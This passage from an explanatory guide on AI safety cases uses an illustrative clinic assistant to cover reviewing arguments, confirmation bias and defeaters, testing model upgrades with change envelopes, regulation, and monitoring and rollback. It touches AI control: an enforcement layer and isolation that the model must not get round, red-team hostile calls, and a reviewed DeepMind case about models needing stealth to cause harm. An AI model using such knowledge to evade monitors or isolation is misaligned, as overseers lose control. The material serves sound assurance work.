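4. List the assumptions, including unstated ones, and look for evidence for each.
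5. Look for counter-arguments that the writer has left out, and write an argument for the opposite conclusion.

A simple way to do the second step is to cross out the model's name in each claim and check whether the claim is still complete. "The layer allows no action that breaks the nine rules" passes, because it is true for any model as long as the isolation holds. "The model misses fewer than 1 per cent of emergencies" is incomplete without the model's name, because it is true of Model L and false of Model S. Barrett and colleagues found a related problem in the DeepMind case. Its top claim used the placeholders "AI model X in deployment Y", but its evidence covered only particular models. The text also described an inability argument but relied partly on human oversight, which belongs in a control argument.

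Borrowed results are harder to spot, because they may be correct for the configuration they came from. In the drafts, both arguments cite the reviewer who caught 30 of 30 planted errors. Suppose all 30 were doses wrong by a factor of ten, planted in Model S's replies. The result supports claim 5 for Model S, but it doesn't show how often the same reviewer would notice a plausible wrong dose in Model L's more fluent writing, so the clinic has to repeat the test for Model L.

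An important assumption in the DeepMind case was that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. DeepMind described the evidence as threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found only a short analogy with human employees. They also found counterexamples in which a single change passed through ordinary controls and caused severe harm without any stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, an error in newly installed software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

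Model L's fourth claim has a similar weakness. A record of where the messages came from doesn't show that they are independent. If staff wrote the 1,000 messages from 200 templates, five from each, and results within a template had a correlation of only 0.1, the test would be equivalent to about 714 independent cases. The upper bound on the miss rate would rise from 0.9 to about 1.1 per cent, and Model L would no longer meet the limit. The clinic would need more varied messages before it could rely on claim 3.

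Hawkins distinguishes two kinds of counter-argument. A rebuttal gives evidence that a claim is false, such as a log entry showing that the assistant cancelled another patient's appointment. An undercutting challenge shows that the evidence doesn't establish the claim, though the claim may still be true. The problem with the templates is of the second kind.

A reviewer should find another omission in claim 5 of both drafts. The figure of nine wrong doses a year for Model S excludes doses that the model invents without opening the prescription record, and staff never review those doses. The clinic could have the layer hold any reply that contains a dose unit or the name of a medicine. This would catch "take 500 mg" but not "take two of the white ones", so the remaining risk needs its own test.

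In the last step, the reviewer assumes that the assistant is unsafe and builds the best argument for that conclusion. Barrett and colleagues wrote three such counter-cases, on the use of tests, the reliance on human oversight, and the lack of evidence about the organisation's own processes. A counter-case for Model L could argue that its margin on emergencies depends on unproven independence, that an unannounced change by the supplier could use up the margin, and that nobody at the clinic would notice for months. If the clinic can't answer this argument, the top claim isn't ready.

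### The criticism that safety cases invite bias

People who write a safety case usually want the system to be approved, and may show confirmation bias by looking for evidence that supports approval and neglecting evidence against it. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson is the best-known critic of safety cases on these grounds. According to Hawkins's summary, she also argues that teams write the case after finishing the design, too late to influence it, and that the case becomes mere paperwork. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research indicating that a case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce.

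Both sides cite the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* reads Charles Haddon-Cave's official report as naming the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the loss, through a "culture of paper safety". Hawkins draws a different lesson from the same report, in which Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" but also concluded that the aircraft would not have been lost if the case had been prepared properly. On both readings, a careless safety case did not protect the crew, but they differ on whether a careful one would have.

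Defenders largely accept the point about bias. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls writing a safety case an example of motivated reasoning, and adds overconfidence and groupthink as likely biases. It recommends a systematic search for defeaters, meaning information that casts doubt on any part of the argument. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby also treat this search as essential to the case, as a hazard log is to safety engineering. They point out that outside reviewers are a good defence but tend to arrive late, so the writer has to look for objections at every step.

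In Hawkins's method, the writer adds a level of claims, then looks for challenges to it before going further. For the clinic, this would mean that before anyone builds the screen, the writer asks how a patient could answer the symptom question wrongly. Clymer and colleagues suggest that institutions review a "risk case" alongside the safety case, so that they consider arguments both for and against the system's safety.

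Writing down objections can also become a formality. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) find in *Defeater Cards* that people describe these objections, called defeaters, inconsistently and in ways that are hard to review. They propose a standard card for each defeater and try it in two case studies. For each objection, the clinic could record the claim it affects, what would follow if it were true, who looked into it and what they found. The entry for the objection about templates would stay open until someone had measured the correlation.

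Habli, Alexander and Hawkins acknowledge that confirmation bias is a credible objection to safety cases, but note that people could ask of any safety activity whether it is effective and worth its cost. A supplier's certificate or a list of passed tests also comes from someone who wants approval, and its omissions may be harder to see. This defence is reasonable, but it doesn't show that looking for defeaters reduces bias. DeepMind had listed several defeaters of its own, and the outside reviewers still found substantial new ones. The reviewers had set out to show that the system was unsafe, which biased them the other way, but the writer can check each objection they raise.

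The clinic can at least measure how well its reviewers find faults. It could give them a copy of the safety case with ten planted errors, such as a test result from an older version of Model L or a rule missing from the policy. If they found six, the clinic would have good reason to expect they had missed some real errors too.

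## Changing the model after release

The clinic's safety case specifies one model configuration, which won't last. The supplier of Model L may release a better version, withdraw the old one or change it without notice. The clinic may want a cheaper model, or need a substitute while a host is down. These events leave different amounts of time for testing. Before an upgrade, both models are usually available, so the clinic can compare them. When a supplier retires a model, it sets the deadline. Switching to a fallback takes seconds, so the clinic has to do all the testing beforehand. The clinic's figures in this section are again illustrative.

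### Which claims survive

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, warns against assuming that evidence for one configuration still holds after a material change. Applying that rule to the whole safety case would force the clinic to start again with every new version of the model. The clinic can avoid most of that work by checking which claims would still be true if the new model produced the worst possible output, and gathering new evidence only for the others.

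| Claim | After a change of model | What the clinic does |
|---|---|---|
| The layer allows no action that breaks the nine rules | Survives if tools, policy and isolation still hold | Reruns the rule tests |
| Messages with a listed symptom word reach the nurse | Survives | Sends a few test messages |
| Nothing gets round the layer | Survives if the new model runs in the same place and is no better at finding flaws | Repeats the connection attempts and hostile calls |
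| The layer can read the model's tool calls | Needs a quick check | Runs some ordinary requests |
| The assistant completes at least 90 per cent of requests | Lapses | Measures it again |
| The model misses fewer than 1 per cent of emergencies | Lapses | Tests again |
| The reviewer catches most wrong doses | Lapses, because the errors may look different | Plants errors in the new model's style |

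A claim that lapses may still be true, but the clinic has no evidence for it until it tests again.

An upgrade can also undermine an enforced claim by adding a tool, such as web search that runs on the supplier's machines. The clinic should therefore compare every line of the old and new configurations.

### Comparing the old model with the new one

Model L missed 4 of the 1,000 test emergencies and Model S missed 30, but these totals don't show whether Model L's four are among the 30. To find out, the clinic has to run both models on the same messages and compare their results on each one.

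| | Model L escalates | Model L misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model S escalates | 967 | 3 |
| Model S misses | 29 | 1 |

Model L is better overall, but it missed three emergencies that Model S caught. These cases are called regressions, and someone should read each one. If all three came from parents writing about a baby, the clinic could send messages about babies straight to the nurse. Three regressions in 1,000 independent cases imply, with 95 per cent confidence, a true rate below about 0.8 per cent, or nine patients a year.

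Only the pairs on which the models differ can show which is better. The models differ on 32 pairs, and 29 of these favour Model L. If the models were equally good, a split this lopsided would occur less than once in 100,000 tests.

Comparing models that are more alike takes far more cases. Suppose a new version of Model L differs from the old one on 1 per cent of emergencies, and is right in 70 per cent of those. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the clinic needs about 47 differing pairs, or about 4,700 emergencies, which is nearly four years' supply. But the new version only has to be good enough, not better than the old one. Every regression is a miss, so 299 independent cases without a miss would support a rate below 1 per cent for both misses and regressions.

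An update can raise a model's average accuracy while changing many of its individual answers. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, trained a Qwen model on medical questions and then tested it on other subjects. Its accuracy on those subjects rose by 1.1 percentage points, but 7.7 per cent of its answers switched between right and wrong, which implies that about 4.4 per cent became right and 3.3 per cent became wrong.

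Some differences between the old and new models' decisions are noise. When Usama and Qadir reran two unchanged models with the questions grouped into different batches, 0.7 per cent of one model's decisions changed and just under 1 per cent of the other's. The clinic should run the old model twice to measure how often its decisions change.

### Declared change envelopes

Developers usually want an update to change some decisions and leave the rest alone. Usama and Qadir ask them to declare, before training, the region of inputs where the update should act. They call this region a change envelope, and any changed decision outside it counts as leakage. If the envelope covers a share *m* of all inputs, then

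overall change rate = *m* × (change rate inside) + (1 − *m*) × (leakage rate)

One of their updates taught a model to file science and technology news under business. The envelope covered 8.9 per cent of the questions, and 23.7 per cent of the decisions inside it changed. The update would therefore have changed 2.1 per cent of all decisions even if nothing outside the envelope had changed. A rule that allowed changes to only 2 per cent of all decisions would have rejected the update for making the changes it was meant to make.

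If the clinic wanted to train Model S to explain prescriptions more clearly, it could apply the method as follows:

1. Write down the envelope, such as conversations in which the patient has pressed the prescription button, and the leakage it will tolerate, such as 2 per cent. Publish a hash of this text, a short code that would reveal any later edit.
2. Train the new version.
3. Run both versions on real messages outside the envelope, but send patients only the old version's replies.
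4. Count the messages on which the two decide differently, for example about whether to escalate. Nobody has to label the right answer.
5. Stop when the count supports the tolerance with 95 per cent confidence.

The last step needs a statistical test designed for repeated checking, because people who keep checking a result tend to stop when it looks good. In a simulation of updates whose leakage was at the 2 per cent limit, recalculating an ordinary bound after every five samples wrongly passed 33 per cent of them, compared with 3.3 per cent for a test designed for repeated checking. If no decision changes, the test for repeated checking needs 172 messages, compared with a theoretical minimum of 149.

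Usama and Qadir tried this on 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions, with models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. After ordinary training on a narrow subject or rule, only 7 to 36 per cent of the changed decisions fell inside the envelope. On Qwen2.5-7B, the leakage rate was 9.9 per cent for the medical update and 21.8 per cent for the news rule. Part of the news rule's leakage occurred because the model had learned to prefer one answer letter, and shuffling the answer options in training reduced the rate to 7.9 per cent.

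Leakage correlated closely with how far an update moved the model's answer probabilities on questions outside the envelope (rank correlation 0.94 over 256 trained variants). The usual remedies, such as training more gently, either left too much leakage or removed much of the intended change. Anchoring worked better than these remedies. It penalises the new version during training for departing from the old version's answers on unlabelled questions in the product's own format. With anchoring, leakage on the same Qwen model fell to 3.3 per cent for the medical update and 1.6 per cent for the news rule. Anchored medical, legal and news updates on two models all passed a 5 per cent tolerance, after 200 to 1,750 samples, and passed again after retraining on questions held back until the end. On Qwen, anchoring removed part of a medical gain that was already small.

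The method is demanding because the operator has to keep the old model running for the comparison and set aside messages that nobody used to train or choose the new one. If the operator tries several candidates on the same messages, it has to apply a stricter standard to each. The same applies to the clinic's own tests, where choosing among four models with one set of emergencies would require 437 cases without a miss instead of 299.

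A certificate of 2 per cent would also be of little use for emergencies. Two per cent of the clinic's 10,000 monthly messages is 200, which could include all 100 emergencies. In practice, one anchored update had only 5.3 per cent leakage overall but changed about 90 per cent of the answers in one small group. The clinic would have to certify emergencies separately, which would require someone to identify them first.

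Free text is harder still. Rerunning an unchanged model with different batches altered the substance of 11 to 21 per cent of its chat replies, and no update passed, so the method could cover the decision to escalate but not a wrong dose in a reply. It also doesn't show whether a change is an improvement. Usama and Qadir tested updated versions of a model, not replacements from another family, and nobody trained Model L to preserve Model S's decisions. The clinic therefore has to rely on the paired test for that replacement.

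### What the rules require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts predetermined change control plans for medical devices. In such a plan, the maker describes future changes, how it will test them and their expected impact. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission. A 2022 amendment to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act gives the plans a legal basis, and the FDA has issued detailed, non-binding guidance on their content.

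British law had no formal provisions for these plans when the MHRA ran the second phase of its AI Airlock. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) mentions draft regulations that would introduce them, but only for products that an Approved Body (an independent certifier) oversees. The draft excludes Class I devices, the lowest-risk class. If the clinic's assistant is a device, its class would determine whether it could use a plan.

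The type of technical change alone doesn't determine how significant the change is. Acting on a skin-cancer tool's output with less confirmation from clinicians could alter the tool's risk and legal class, even if the model stayed the same. For NHS England's tool for summarising patient records, a new underlying model could be a major or minor change, depending on whether it belonged to the same family and reasoned in the same way as the old one. The tool's draft plan covers such replacements and rules out any that fail the measures staff monitor while the tool is in use, such as the hallucination rate.

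MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, on a February 2026 meeting about monitoring and change control, reports that delegates thought switching to another version of the underlying model would mostly fall outside a plan. They were more comfortable with small changes to instructions. They also worried that a series of minor updates could add up to a significant change, so the clinic should compare each new version with both the previous version and the one it originally assessed.

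In September 2026, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare published 44 recommendations. The sixth is for change control plans that limit planned changes to adaptive devices, according to a summary on Mondaq. The MHRA accepted all 44 in October. According to Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026), the law does not change immediately, but the MHRA intends to publish draft guidance on the plans by December 2026 and a roadmap by spring 2027. The MHRA will also explore "master files" for general-purpose models. If these work as they do for other medical products, the supplier of Model L could give the regulator details that it withholds from the clinic.

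The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes from continued learning are exempt if the provider predetermined them in that assessment. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 and August 2028. A company selling a product like the clinic's in the EU would have to check whether the product counts as high-risk.

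| Rule or document | Status |
|---|---|
| FDA change control plans | Law, with non-binding guidance on content |
| EU rule on substantial modification | Law, with high-risk duties still to start |
| UK draft regulations on change control plans | Proposal |
| MHRA's Airlock reports | Findings and opinions, not formal guidance |
| The National Commission's 44 recommendations | Proposals that the MHRA has accepted |

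### Tying each claim to its configuration

People can easily forget to update a safety case when the product changes. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes a "living" safety case that software checks before each release. Each safety claim becomes a record with a measured value, the measurement method, the evidence and the test conditions. A hash ties the evidence to the exact file tested. If the file changes, the old record no longer matches, and an automated gate can block the release.

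For Model S, the clinic could hash the model file, the serving software and the instructions together, so that changing an instruction would automatically mark the emergency test as out of date. The clinic can't do this for Model L, because it never receives the file. It can only hash its own instructions and settings and record the supplier's version name, which may stay the same when the model changes.

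Zhao built a prototype and tried it on a system that retrieves documents to answer questions. The gate can check that a required result exists and meets its threshold, but a person still has to judge whether the test cases were independent and whether they resembled real patients' messages.

### Monitoring, restriction and rollback

The clinic needs another way to notice an unannounced change to Model L. Each night, it can send the same 200 invented messages and count how many decisions differ from a recorded baseline. If noise alone changes 1 per cent of decisions, about two will differ on a normal night. An alarm set to go off when eight or more differ would do so by chance about once in two and a half years. Usama and Qadir found that changes were most common where the old model was close to choosing another answer, so the set should include borderline messages as well as clear emergencies.

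Reading a sample of real messages detects missed emergencies much more slowly. Suppose Model L's miss rate rises to 5 per cent, and it misses five emergencies a month among the roughly 9,300 messages that don't otherwise reach the nurse. If she reads 500 of those messages a month, she will take nearly four months on average to find a missed emergency. She should still read them, because she may find kinds of message that the nightly set lacks, but the clinic can't rely on the sample for a prompt warning.

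| Signal | Claim affected | First response |
|---|---|---|
| The diary shows a change that the layer did not allow | Nothing gets round the layer | Withdraw the booking and prescription tools |
| Eight or more decisions differ in the nightly set | All measured claims | Have a nurse read every message until the clinic has tested again |
| A patient or hospital reports a missed emergency | Miss rate | Investigate; roll back if the rate exceeds the limit |
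| The reviewer misses planted errors or approves replies faster | Review of doses | Shorten her queue and test her again |
| The layer refuses many more calls | Completion rate | Look for an attack or a changed model |
| Replies start to contain diagnoses | Stated use | Restrict the replies and check the product's legal status |

The MHRA's workshop suggested treating shorter review times as a sign that people are relying too much on a system, although staff may also speed up for good reasons. The MHRA also advises setting thresholds by clinical importance, because a change can show up in a large sample and still be too small to matter to patients.

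MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) includes a precedent for the last signal, in a study that the company TORTUS wrote about its own scribe. A filter against hallucinations reduced the share of text that went beyond the product's purpose from 2.2 to 0.3 per cent in virtual tests, but only from 2.9 to 1.3 per cent in real use.

Restricting the product is usually faster than replacing the model, because ordinary software can immediately remove a tool or send every message to a nurse. A rollback requires the old model, its instructions and its safety case, all of which must still suit the product. The workshop's delegates pointed out that going back to working without AI may be unrealistic once staffing and routines have changed.

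The clinic can keep the Model S file indefinitely, although the software that runs it will need security updates. The supplier may withdraw Model L. Before that happens, the clinic should save Model L's answers to the full test set so that it can make a paired comparison with a successor. Collecting 299 fresh emergencies takes about three months, so the clinic should ask for a contract with at least six months' notice. If the supplier withdraws the model sooner and no tested replacement is ready, the clinic has to go back to the fixed message and the reception queue.

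### Replacing Model S with Model L

Suppose the clinic released the assistant with Model S, the symptom question and a nurse who reads every message. It now wants to move to Model L and reviews its original claims.

The layer's nine rules stay as they are. Staff rerun the tests in which they delete each rule in turn, to confirm that nobody has altered the policy. The layer's record of earlier prescription requests also stays in place, so changing the model can't allow a patient whose request is still unanswered to get a second supply.

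The isolation claim no longer applies as written because it describes Model S's server. The clinic replaces it with the claim about the supplier's service, checks that the built-in tools are off and repeats the connection attempts from its own program. If testers can now obtain a stronger model than they used before, they repeat the hostile calls too. The clinic must also decide what to do with the old server. If it keeps Model S as a backup, the old isolation claim must stay in force alongside the new one.

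The symptom question is ordinary software, so it still works. Under the safety case for Model L, the clinic could remove the question and no longer have the nurse read every message, but that is a separate change, and perhaps a more significant one than the new model. The clinic therefore changes the model first and keeps both safeguards for a month. This will take 56 hours of the nurse's time, and she will see about 100 real emergencies. If Model L missed 5 per cent of them, the chance of her seeing no misses would be less than 1 per cent.

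For emergencies, the clinic relies on Model L's own test, but it still has to show that the messages were independent enough. It also has to deal with the three regressions before it removes the safeguards.

Staff also repeat the dose test and retest the reviewer with new planted errors. They search for attacks on Model L and retry the ones that worked on Model S. They then confirm that Model L completes 98 per cent of ordinary requests with the layer in place.

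### Falling back to Model S during an outage

Some months later, Model L's supplier has a three-day outage. The clinic's standing fallback is the fixed message and the reception queue, which require no evidence about any model. But the clinic receives about 1,000 messages in three days, including 300 requests for bookings, cancellations or prescriptions. At five minutes each, reception would need 25 hours to handle those requests, which is as much time as it can normally spend on failed requests in a month. Model S would complete 92 per cent of them, leaving reception with 24 requests, or two hours of work.

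The clinic can use Model S only under the safety case for Model S. About ten of the 1,000 messages describe an emergency. If Model S took over Model L's role with no other changes, the chance that it would miss at least one is about 26 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for Model L. When the clinic switches models, it must therefore also bring back the symptom question and the nurse's reading of every message. Reading 1,000 messages takes her less than six hours over the three days. At night, when no nurse is on duty, the software continues to use only the fixed message.

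The rules on appointments and prescriptions hold during the switch if both models' calls go through the same layer and use the same history. It is less certain that Model S's server is still isolated if it has stood idle for months, so the clinic has to keep it up to date and repeat the connection attempts regularly. If an update changes the serving software, the tests of Model S lapse too. The reviewer also needs occasional practice with Model S's errors, because she has become used to Model L's.

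When Model S replaces Model L, the software closes each open conversation with the fixed message and puts it in the nurse's queue, in case it contains a symptom. If a conversation continued, Model S would receive Model L's earlier replies as part of its input, and nobody has tested that combination. Patients who write again start a new conversation with Model S.

When the supplier's service returns, it may be running a different version of Model L. The clinic sends it the 200 nightly messages before switching back, and keeps Model S and the nurse in place if eight or more decisions have changed.
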